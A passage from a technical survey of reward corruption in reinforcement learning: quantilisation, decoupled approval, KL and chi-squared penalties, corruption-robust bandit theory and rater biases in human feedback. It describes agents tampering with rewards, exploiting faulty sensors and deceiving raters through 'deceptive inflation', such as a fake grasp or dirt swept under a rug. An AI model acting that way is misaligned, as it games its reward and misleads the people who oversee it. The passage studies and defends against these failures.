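Everitt and colleagues call the source of the corruption unimportant in the standard process, where each state reports only on itself. A short circuit and a biased supervisor who overrates showering produce the same function $f_s$. The source matters once feedback is decoupled, so that states can also report on each other. A sensory fault depends on where the robot is, not on which state it is asking about, so reports made from the kitchen can correct those made from the shower. The supervisor overrates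 showering whichever room the robot is in, so all the reports agree on the wrong value and a vote among them selects it. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest analysing irrational supervisors under different assumptions.

When an error depends on the situation, the designer also has to know whether it comes from the place of observation or from the thing observed. This is a finer difference in the error's structure, and the source of the error doesn't always show which kind it is. For example, a human judge fell for the fake grasp, but a second camera would have exposed the error.

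*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a practical training method. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks its supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor scores 1, or press a button that adds 10 to whatever score arrives at that step, which the supervisor scores 0. Under standard training, pressing the button earns 10 and working earns 1, so the agent learns to press it. Suppose instead that the agent asks the supervisor to score an action drawn separately from the one it takes, and that it presses the button with probability $p$. The average score is then $10p$ when it asks about pressing the button and $1 + 10p$ when it asks about working, so working scores 1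 higher whatever $p$ is.

The method depends on tampering adding the same amount to every score. A button that replaced every score with 10, for example, would erase the difference between the two actions. The theory also assumes a supervisor who can foresee an action's long-term consequences. In a simulated 3D world where tampering was possible, standard agents tampered and decoupled agents did not.

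An agent with only one source of reward information can sometimes detect corruption by comparing neighbouring states. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true reward changes only gradually between nearby states, so that a corrupt state stands out as a spike. The paper's algorithm ranks states by how badly their rewards clash with those of other states and discards them until no clash remains. In a small grid where two corners showed a reward of 11 but had a true reward of 6, a standard agent earned a true reward of 48 per episode. With the algorithm it earned 64, as much as an agent trained on the true reward, but it needed nearly twice as many episodes. The designer has to supply a measure of distance under which the true reward changes gradually but corrupt rewards stand out.

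### Picking at random among the good options

An agent that can't cross-check its reward readings can still avoid relying only on the highest one. Everitt and colleagues describe a quantilising agent, an idea they take from Jessica Taylor. It visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, picks one at random and stays there.

At most $q$ states on the list are corrupt, and in the worst case these are worth nothing. The others are worth at least $\delta$. If high rewards are as plentiful as assumed above, the list contains at least $(1-\delta)|S|$ of the $|S|$ states, so the agent's expected true reward per step is at least

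$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)|S|}\right).$$

A high threshold raises the first factor but shortens the list, which makes a corrupt pick more likely. The best compromise is $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, and it gives

$$\text{regret per step} \le 1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2.$$

In a house with 1,000 states and one stuck sensor, the threshold is about 0.97 and the list has about 32 states. The robot gives up about 3% of the reward by accepting a lower reading, and another 3% because it may pick the shower. Its regret is therefore at most about 0.06, against 0.999 for the agents that maximise. The bound rises to 0.19 if 1% of the states are corrupt and to 0.53 if 10% are. These figures are averages over the random pick, and with one stuck sensor about one robot in 32 ends up in the shower permanently and earns nothing.

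Randomising helps only if the corrupt states coincide with the states the agent prefers. Everitt and colleagues compare it with shuffling a list before sorting it by Quicksort, which is fast on most lists but very slow on a few. Shuffling protects against an unlucky or deliberately bad ordering but gains nothing if the list is already in random order. Similarly, if corruption were unrelated to the agent's preferences, its most preferred state would be corrupt only 0.1% of the time.

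A sensor stuck at 1 can lead a robot to favour the place where its reward is wrong, even without an adversary. The short circuit may be in the shower by accident, but the robot prefers the shower to everywhere else because the sensor reads 1 there. A sensor stuck at 0 would drive the robot away from the shower, so randomising its choices because of that error would lose reward for no benefit.

The agent also has to randomise over states rather than actions. Two common exploration rules randomise over actions. The ε-greedy rule occasionally takes a random action, and soft-max takes each action with a probability that rises with its estimated value. If one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward, both rules send the agent to the corrupt state nearly all the time. A quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states, so it picks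 the good one half the time.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. The last column gives the expected reward from picking uniformly at random among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

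| Goal tiles | Q-learning (ε-greedy) | Soft-max | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Even draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The results are close to those of the even draw with two or four goal tiles but worse with one, where the method hardly beats soft-max at the threshold of 0.8. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so they should have produced the same list, and the paper doesn't explain why they differed. Results also varied widely between runs, as expected when each run depends on a single tile.

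Few real tasks let an agent earn reward by staying put. Everitt and colleagues define a version that picks at random among whole policies, but it has to evaluate every policy first, and they call it unsuitable for practical use. They speculate that it would do well in the boat race, where circling the lagoon scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy, so an agent that gave up about 20% of the observed reward could choose from a wide range of policies that win.

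A quantilising agent draws from a distribution of behaviour that its designer trusts, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the more basic difficulty that it isn't clear where this distribution comes from. An even draw over the states of a house is reasonable enough, but one over everything a language model could write would produce gibberish. The threshold is also tempting to raise, because doing so seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

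### A penalty for drifting from a trusted policy

Language models do come with a distribution that designers partly trust, namely the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training on human feedback usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from this starting policy $\pi_0$. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

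where $y$ ranges over possible answers. An answer adds a lot to the sum if it has become both common and much likelier than before. The hope is that the reward is accurate near the starting policy and that the penalty keeps the model there.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a KL penalty can fail if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high observed reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

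For example, suppose the starting model produces an answer with an observed reward above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. A new policy copies the starting model, except that it gives such answers with probability $10/t$. That adds at least about 10 to its average observed reward. The KL divergence is 0.15 for $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.0003 for $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. If the starting model's probability were instead $e^{-t}$, a light tail, the divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

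At the higher threshold, the new policy gives the same answers as the old one 99.999% of the time, so its true reward hardly changes unless the true reward is also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Robust averages, which reduce the effect of heavy-tailed noise, don't help here because a reward model always gives the same answer the same absurd score.

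The outlook is much better if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Weakening the penalty can then raise the true reward without limit, provided the true reward has no upper limit. Without independence, selecting for high scores can fail even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. For example, if errors occur only on answers of middling quality, nearly all the highest scores belong to middling answers with large errors, so those are the answers that get selected.

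Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, whose scores mostly appeared light-tailed. They also searched for text that would score as high as possible under one of them. A policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03, so this text can't inflate the reward much at a small divergence. A stronger search might find text that inflates it more. Catastrophic policies are also only one of many kinds that score well, and training need not end up at one.

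A bounded reward rules the phenomenon out, but the penalty can still be insufficient. The observed reward in the shower never exceeds 1. If the starting policy spends 0.1% of its time there, a policy that stays there permanently has a KL divergence of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ from it, which won't deter a lightly penalised agent. Bounding a reward can also distort it. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would learn to ignore huge gains and losses if its designer clipped its profits.

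A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier online post about the result, objected that rewards so rare yet large enough to change a policy would be trivial to spot as outliers. The post's author called the criticism fair and said the worry was about future training methods that might hide such rewards from people.

The same post suggests another remedy: capping how many times likelier any action can become, much as quantilisation does. In the 1,000-state house, choosing evenly among 32 states makes each about 31 times as likely as choosing evenly among all 1,000 would. The chance of ending up in the shower rises from 0.1% to about 3%, and can't rise further. At the higher threshold, the catastrophic policy made its extreme answers ten trillion times likelier, but this barely raised the KL divergence, which is an average.

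Other penalties also react more strongly to large ratios. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. For the catastrophic policy it is about 100,000 at $t = 1{,}000$ and 100 million at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, so the exploit becomes more expensive as it becomes more extreme. They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

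$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac1\rho\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{obs}}}{\sigma_{\text{obs}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gain over the starting policy, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward under that policy, and $\rho$, which must be positive, is the correlation between true and observed reward under that policy. If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward has improved.

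Laidlaw and colleagues also apply the penalty to the states an agent visits, not just to its choices in each state, because a small change in behaviour can lead the agent to entirely new states. One of their tests closely resembles the shower. A robot waters tomatoes, and under a sprinkler all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The starting policy earned a true reward of 5.86, and training without a penalty lowered it to 2.35. The usual KL penalty on actions gave 6.33, and the chi-squared penalty on states and actions gave 9.17. Both results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer normally can't observe.

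In the most recent reply, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the Rényi divergence, a family of measures whose order $\alpha$ sets how heavily large probability ratios count. KL is the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and the divergence at $\alpha = 2$ is a function of chi-squared. They prove that bounding the Rényi divergence also bounds how far the observed reward can rise, provided its tails fall at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$ for some $\theta > 0$. This covers many heavy tails but not the $t^{-3}$ tail above. The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues does apply to that tail, because its variance is finite. A bound on the observed reward doesn't guarantee that the true reward improves.

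Zhang and colleagues also trained a small language model on reward scores that they had raised to a high power to make the tails heavy. They used a stronger reward model's scores as a stand-in for the true reward. These scores rose and then collapsed during training under the KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under the Rényi penalties. But all the runs used the same penalty coefficient, and the Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so part of the benefit may have come from a stronger penalty.

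## Theory of an adversary with a limited budget

The corruption budget $C$ of Lykouris and colleagues limits how much an adversary may change the rewards in total, but not which rewards it may change. When rewards are 0 or 1, $C$ is the number of rounds the adversary may corrupt. Theorists study how fast an agent's regret must grow with $C$.

Without corruption, a good agent's regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\log T/\Delta$ for each inferior option, where $\Delta$ is that option's gap to the best one. Ideally, corruption would add only a fixed multiple of $C$ to the regret, or a fixed amount per altered reward. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) points out that measuring regret with the altered rewards instead of the true ones would change it by at most order $C$.

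### How 65 altered rewards cost nearly 100,000

Many bandit algorithms are optimistic. For each option, the agent works out the highest average reward that its data still make plausible, and it picks the option with the highest such figure. In the standard algorithm, UCB, the figure in round $t$ for an option with $n$ tries and an observed average of $\hat\mu$ is

$$\hat\mu + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}.$$

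The second term is a bonus for options the agent has seldom tried, so that a run of bad luck doesn't rule an option out for good.

Suppose an adversary erases every success at door A for a million rounds. A's observed average is then 0, so its figure is just the bonus. Door B's figure settles just above 0.5. The agent returns to A only when $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$ exceeds 0.5, or equivalently when $n$ is below $8\ln t$. By round one million, it has opened A about 110 times. About 65 of those tries succeeded, so the adversary has altered that many rewards. In nearly all the other rounds, the agent opened B and lost 0.1, for a total of almost 100,000. With unaltered rewards, it would have opened B about 2,800 times and lost a total of 280.

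UCB's efficiency makes it vulnerable. It rarely tries an option that looks poor, so an adversary needs to alter only a few rewards.

Elimination algorithms have the same weakness. They try all options in turn, put a confidence interval around each option's average reward, and permanently drop an option once its interval lies entirely below another's. Lykouris and colleagues use intervals that extend $\sqrt{\ln(2KT/\delta)/n}$ on either side of the average, where $K$ is the number of options, $T$ the number of rounds, $n$ the number of times the option has been tried, and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure. For two doors, a million rounds and $\delta = 0.01$, this is $\sqrt{19.8/n}$. If the adversary erases A's successes from the start, the agent drops A after about 320 tries at each door, which takes 190 erasures. The adversary can then stop, because the agent will never open A again.

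### Wider intervals and slower elimination

If the agent knows $C$, it can allow for the altered rewards by adding $C/n$ to the half-width of each interval, because altering $C$ rewards can shift an average of $n$ rewards by at most $C/n$. With $C = 190$, the half-width after 320 tries rises from 0.25 to 0.84, and the agent keeps both doors. A's average recovers as unaltered rewards accumulate. The agent drops B after about 17,500 tries at each door instead of 7,900, and its regret is about 1,750 instead of 790, an increase of about 5 per altered reward.

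With this protection, the agent needs extra tries even if nobody attacks, about 14,500 in total with the same wide intervals. The protection also requires the value of $C$, which the agent rarely has.

When $C$ is unknown, Lykouris and colleagues run several elimination learners side by side and pick one at random to act in each round, choosing learner $\ell$ with probability about $2^{-\ell}$. The eighth learner acts in one round out of 256, so on average it encounters less than one of the 190 altered rewards. It learns slowly, but the corruption has little effect on it, and whenever it drops an option, the seven faster learners must drop it too. Until then, the faster learners may be choosing an inferior option. With more corruption, the first learner that can withstand it is a slower one, so the regret is multiplied by $C$. Ignoring logarithms, it is of order $KC/\Delta$ for each inferior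 option.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) replaced this product with a sum. Its algorithm keeps trying every option. It works in periods of growing length, and in each period it tries each option about $1/\hat\Delta^2$ times, where $\hat\Delta$ is the option's gap as estimated in the previous period. A good option that looked terrible early on still gets a few tries, and its estimate recovers. The corruption then adds a term of order $KC$ to the regret bound.

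The factor $K$ remained because the adversary could influence the length of the periods. By spending its budget in one period, it could make the next one much longer and so force extra tries of inferior options. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, make the lengths independent of the rewards and give the spare rounds to the option that currently looks best. Their regret is of order

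$$C + \sum_{k:\,\Delta_k>0} \frac{\log^2 T}{\Delta_k}.$$

*Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) achieves regret of order $\log T + C$ with a method that directly adjusts the probability of choosing each option.

These two bounds hold for average regret. Guarantees that hold with very high probability can be harder to get when $C$ is unknown. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) studies a seller who sets a price for each customer, and proves that no algorithm can keep its regret to order $C + \log T$ with probability $1-1/T$ for every value of $C$ without knowing $C$. This is true even if the adversary must fix its attack in advance.

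### From doors to many states

In a problem with many states, an adversary can alter the state an action leads to as well as its reward. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first guarantees for this case. The agent plays many episodes of $H$ steps each, and $C$ is the number of episodes the adversary corrupts.

Elimination alone explores too passively here. If the reward lies behind ten correct left-or-right choices, an agent that picks at random among the remaining actions finds it once in 1,024 episodes on average. Optimistic exploration would find it much faster, but an adversary can exploit optimism. The paper combines elimination with optimistic exploration and lets slower, more robust learners overrule faster ones. The regret is of order $C\sqrt T + C^2$ in the worst case.

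Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this to $\sqrt T + C^2$. They treat each policy as one option in a bandit problem and apply the method of Gupta, Koren and Talwar. They also measure the size of the changes, $C^r$ for rewards and $C^p$ for transitions, instead of counting altered episodes. Their corruption term is $(1+C^p)(C^p+C^r)$. If the adversary alters only rewards, $C^p$ is zero and the term is $C^r$, so it is quadratic only when transitions are altered. The algorithm is too slow for all but small problems.

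Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, removed the square. They too run several learners, each designed for a different value of $C$. A learner that assumes little corruption learns fast but may be wrong, and one that assumes a lot is safe but wasteful. A supervising algorithm divides the episodes among them and discards a learner whose results its assumed $C$ cannot explain. Without knowing $C$, the agent's regret is of order

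$$\min\left(\frac1\Delta,\ \sqrt T\right) + C,$$

where $\Delta$ is now the gap between the best policy and the second best.

The table shows the worst-case formulas for a million episodes, each with a total reward of at most 1. It leaves out logarithms and factors that depend on the number of states, actions and steps, so its entries are useful only for comparison with each other.

| Result | Order of regret | $C = 10$ | $C = 100$ | $C = 1{,}000$ |
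|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues | $C\sqrt T + C^2$ | 10,100 | 110,000 | no guarantee |
| Chen, Du and Jamieson | $\sqrt T + C^2$ | 1,100 | 11,000 | no guarantee |
| Wei and colleagues | $\sqrt T + C$ | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

### Why the cost cannot fall below order C

A better algorithm can't make the corruption term much smaller, because the adversary can always use its budget to make two options look the same. In the two-door example, it turns one in six of A's successes into failures, so A appears to succeed 50% of the time, just like B. This changes a tenth of A's rewards, so a budget of 10 lasts about 100 rounds.

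In a second world, A really succeeds only 40% of the time, but the adversary turns one in six of its failures into successes, so A again appears to succeed 50% of the time. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart during those 100 rounds. If it mostly opens A, it loses in the second world, and if it mostly opens B, it loses in the first. Whatever it does, its average loss in one of them is at least 0.05 per round, or 5 in total, which is half the budget. Lykouris and colleagues give this kind of argument for two options with a gap of 1, and *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses a similar construction in a problem where the best option changes with the situation.

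*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding result for many states. The result covers problems in which $d$ numerical features describe each state and action, and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. In the worst case, any algorithm's regret on these problems is at least of order $HdC$. The paper's algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt T + C$, so its dependence on $C$ is the best possible. In the lower-bound proof, the adversary alters transitions and the agent knows the reward function. If the adversary alters rewards instead, the two-door example already gives a lower bound of order $C$, because a bandit is a problem with one state.

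Some recent bounds appear to beat this limit because they use a different definition of regret. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026), for example, gives a regret bound of order $U + \sqrt{UC}$, where $U$ grows only as $\log^2 T$. Hu and Chen note that, for bandits, converting between the definitions brings back a term of order $C$.

### A fixed number or a fixed rate

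Whether a regret of order $C$ is acceptable depends on how fast $C$ grows with the number of tries. Ten altered rewards are enough to make door B look better than door A after 50 tries at A, but after 1,000 tries they lower A's observed success rate by only 0.01.

An adversary who can alter 10% of rewards forever has a budget of $0.1\,T$ over $T$ rounds. This is enough to disguise door A indefinitely, because the disguise requires altering exactly a tenth of A's rewards. In at least one of the two worlds, any algorithm loses at least 50,000 over a million rounds and at least 100,000 over two million, so more data doesn't bring its average loss there below 0.05 per round.

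A sensor that flips 10% of rewards at random makes as many errors as the adversary, but its errors only narrow the gap between the doors, while the adversary chooses its changes to remove the gap entirely. About 1.6 times as much data makes up for the sensor's errors. With these random errors, Gajane and colleagues' lower bound on regret is only about 106 over a million rounds.

An agent can sometimes learn which door is better even if the adversary alters a fixed fraction of the rewards. If the adversary may alter at most 2% of the rewards at each door, A's average will appear to be at least 0.58 and B's at most 0.52, so an agent that keeps sampling both will rank them correctly. However low the rate, the adversary can still hide the difference between two doors if it is small enough.

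### Who moves first

In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, the adversary alters the rewards before the agent draws its action, knowing how likely each action is but not which one the agent will take. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, call this corruption. They call it an attack when the adversary sees the action before deciding whether to alter its reward.

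Randomness protects the agent only against an adversary who must commit before the agent chooses. Suppose the agent opens door A at random in 1% of rounds. This adversary has to spoil A's reward in about 100 rounds to affect one observation, and every spoiled reward counts against its budget. An attacker who sees the agent's choice first can wait until the agent opens A, so it uses budget in only one round.

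Wang, Zuo and colleagues compare the best known regret in the two models:

| | Corruption (adversary moves first) | Attack (adversary moves second) |
|---|---|---|
| Known budget | $\sum_k \log T/\Delta_k + C$ | $\sum_k \log T/\Delta_k + KC$ |
| Unknown budget | $\sum_k \log^2 T/\Delta_k + C$ | $\sqrt{KT} + KC^2$ |

The factor $K$ appears because an attacker can make the best of $K$ options look like one of the others. The agent then tries the best option about once every $K$ rounds. The attacker uses its budget only in those rounds, so a budget of $C$ lasts for about $KC$ rounds.

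The squared dependence on the budget has a different cause. An agent whose regret is only $\sqrt T$ without an attack can't try options that look clearly inferior many more than about $\sqrt T$ times. An attacker who makes the best option look inferior therefore needs a budget of only about $\sqrt T$, and the agent loses an amount proportional to $T$, the square of that budget. In a million rounds, around 1,000 well-timed changes can be enough, while an adversary who moves before the agent needs a number of changes proportional to the million rounds.

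Wang, Zuo and colleagues prove that an agent that doesn't know the adversary's budget $C$, and whose regret without corruption is of order $\sqrt T$, can't avoid a $C^2$ term in its regret under corruption. The bound of Wei and colleagues has no $C^2$ term because their adversary must choose its corruption before the agent acts. Chen, Du and Jamieson also analyse an adversary who sees each action first, and their regret bound for this case is of order $\sqrt T + C^2$, even if the adversary alters only rewards.

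The order of moves also matters when options share features, so that trying one reveals something about the others. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are a linear function of $d$ features. The corruption term is of order $\sqrt d\,C$ if the adversary moves first and $dC$ if it moves second, and neither can be improved. With 100 features, these are $10C$ and $100C$. An agent that picks its actions by a fixed rule gets the larger term in both cases, because the adversary can predict what it will do, as it could with UCB in the two-door example. The paper also shows that moving second is equivalent to moving first when only the changes the agent observes count toward the adversary's budget.

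The newest result concerns an even harder problem, in which the true rewards may also change adversarially from round to round. Algorithms for that setting usually weight each reward by the inverse of its option's probability. For example, if the agent picks an option 1% of the time and earns 1, it records 100, to make up for the 99% of rounds in which it didn't look. Against an adversary who commits first, this is harmless on average, because the agent rarely sees the inflated error. An attacker can stay silent until the agent picks the rare option, and then each unit of budget shifts the estimate by 100. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, replace the inverse probabilities with weights that limit how far one reward can move an estimate. For $K$ options, their regret is of order

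$$\sqrt{dT\log K} + dC,$$

ignoring other logarithms. The first term matches the best known result without corruption, and the second matches the lower bound. The agent has to know $C$. For a continuous range of actions, the method needs a grid whose size is exponential in $d$, so a fast algorithm with the same guarantee is still missing.

An error that reacts to the agent's current action is much more dangerous than one that reacts only to its past behaviour, so a designer needs to know which kind the agent faces. Click fraud was one of the examples that motivated the model in which the adversary moves first, but a bot that sees which ad is on the page before it decides whether to click moves second. Construction next to a restaurant doesn't react to the current action, since it lowers the restaurant's ratings whether or not the platform recommends it that day.

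### When the data are already collected

Sometimes the agent can't experiment and has to learn from a fixed dataset, such as records of past medical treatments. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) considers an adversary who can inspect the dataset and replace a fraction $\epsilon$ of its records. In problems with $d$ features and $H$ steps, no algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than order $Hd\epsilon$ between its policy's expected return and the best policy's, even if the adversary alters only rewards. Collecting more data doesn't reduce this gap, because the number of altered records grows with the dataset.

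The factor $d$ arises because the adversary can concentrate its changes on one combination of state and action. Suppose the records cover 20 combinations, and the adversary may alter 1% of the records. The rarest combination makes up at most 5% of the records, so an adversary who targets only that combination can corrupt at least a fifth of its records.

If the adversary can alter only a fixed total, the damage shrinks as the dataset grows. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) proves that a total corruption of $\zeta$ in $n$ records adds a loss of order $\zeta/n$. Until $\zeta$ reaches about $\sqrt n$, or 1,000 for a million records, corruption does no more harm than ordinary sampling error, up to constant factors. Ye and colleagues obtain the same rate for altered transitions.

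Not knowing the amount of corruption is a bigger problem offline. A dataset of 1,000 records from the two doors might contain 50 from A, with 30 successes, and 950 from B, with 475 successes. If the records are unaltered, A is better, at 0.60 against 0.50. But if someone turned ten of A's failures into successes, altering 1% of the dataset, A's true record is 20 out of 50 and B is better. An algorithm that learns well from unaltered data has to choose A, and because it sees the same records in both cases, it is wrong in the second. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do well in both cases without knowing $\epsilon$, unless the data cover every option well. An agent that could still experiment would open A a few thousand more times.

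An agent that knows $\epsilon$ can be pessimistic and assign each option the lowest value that the budget allows. This gives 0.40 for A and 0.49 for B, so the agent chooses B. In general, a pessimistic agent finds a policy close to the best one the data cover, with a loss that grows as $\sqrt\epsilon$. More recent work applies the same corruption model to other data, including human preference labels in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026).

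Bounds that grow with the number of features $d$ are useless when there are more features than records, as is common with large models. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only $s$ of the features matter, but not that we know which ones. The usual pessimistic method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at every state and action, and in this setting the penalties become too large for any useful guarantee. The paper's algorithm avoids these penalties by evaluating one policy at a time and then improving it. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data is corrupted, the resulting loss grows as $\sqrt{s\epsilon}$ instead of $\sqrt{d\epsilon}$, which is about 32 times smaller when 10 features out of 10,000 matter. The estimator behind this bound is generally too slow to compute. A faster one exists, but the corruption term in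 its squared error is of order $\sqrt\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon$, which for 1% corruption means 0.1 instead of 0.01.

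## Theory of human judgement as a reward signal

A rater who picks the better of two answers doesn't report a reward, so training has to infer one from many such choices. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a reward $r$ and assumes that a rater prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i-r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

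Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, raters choose the better one 73% of the time. A gap of 3 raises this to 95%, and a gap of 0.2 lowers it to 55%. To train a reward model, designers find the rewards that make the observed labels most probable, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. For a single pair with 73 votes against 27, the fitted gap is $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1.

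The model therefore assumes that raters often make mistakes when two answers are close in quality and rarely do when they are far apart. It also assumes that nothing else about the answers or the rater affects the label, and that each label is independent of the others. The mistakes carry information about how far apart the answers are. If raters always chose the better answer, their labels would show the order of the answers but not the distances between them, and the fitted gaps would grow without limit.

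A rater's accidental misclick is as likely on an obvious pair as on a close one, so it doesn't fit a model in which errors become rarer as the reward gap grows. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Half of those random answers are right on average, so the assumption is equivalent to a faulty sensor that flips 5% of labels. This allowance limits how much any one wrong label can affect the learned rewards. At a reward gap of 6, the model without the allowance assigns a probability of 0.25% to a label favouring the worse option, so a single misclick strongly pushes the estimated gap down. With the allowance, the probability is about 5%, and the misclick has little effect.

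### How people depart from the model

Some departures come from what raters notice. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a longer, slightly wrong one is worth 0.7, but every rater unknowingly adds 0.5 for length. Raters will prefer the wrong answer 55% of the time. Adding raters won't correct this, because they all share the bias. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from cues in the question.

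Other departures come from what raters can't see. Let $J$ be a policy's average true return, $E^+$ the average amount by which raters overestimate it, and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Training then maximises

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-.$$

If a policy looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, it must have a higher $E^+$ or a lower $E^-$ than the best policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves a theorem of this form, calling the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. A cleaning robot that sweeps dirt under the rug is engaging in deceptive inflation, as in the fake grasp. A robot that spends half its shift showing clean floors to the camera is engaging in overjustification. It deceives nobody, but it gives up cleaning time to correct the rater's low opinion of it.

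Raters also judge a learner against its own past behaviour. In an experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain cells, scoring each step from −50 to 50. The dog's behaviour was in fact scripted. For two rounds it was bad (it crossed the forbidden cells), alright (it took a detour) or good (it took the shortest permitted route). In the third round every dog took the detour. People who had watched a bad dog gave the first step of that detour an average of +9.8, while people who had watched a good one gave it −10.8.

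The paper models such feedback as the advantage function,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and then following the policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi$ is the expected return from following $\pi$ throughout. If the bad, alright and good routes are worth 1, 2 and 3, the detour earns 2 − 1 = +1 from a bad dog and 2 − 3 = −1 from a good one. The formula gets the direction of the change right but not the level: people who had watched an alright dog gave the same step −18.3, where it predicts 0.

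Under this formula, feedback for the best action falls to zero once the dog always takes it. An agent that treats feedback as reward can therefore unlearn what it has mastered. The paper's algorithm, COACH, avoids this by using the feedback as the advantage in its policy updates. If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a local optimum, and *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) extends the proof to a version that also credits earlier actions. The dog's trainer reacts to the learner much as an adaptive attacker does, but the trainer's reactions follow a known rule, so the agent can learn from them and needs no protection against them.

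The same idea applies to preference labels. Suppose a robot fails to reach its goal in two clips but moves closer to it in one. If only reaching the goal earns a reward, both clips have a total reward of 0, and the Bradley–Terry model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. People prefer the clip with progress, so *RoDiF* (2026) uses advantages instead of rewards in the formula.

### When raters want different things

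Raters can also disagree without anyone being mistaken. The table shows how much three groups of raters value answers X, Y and Z.

| Share of raters | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If every rater reliably picks the answer worth more to them, answer X can get 60% of the votes against Y and 60% against Z, while Y gets 90% against Z.

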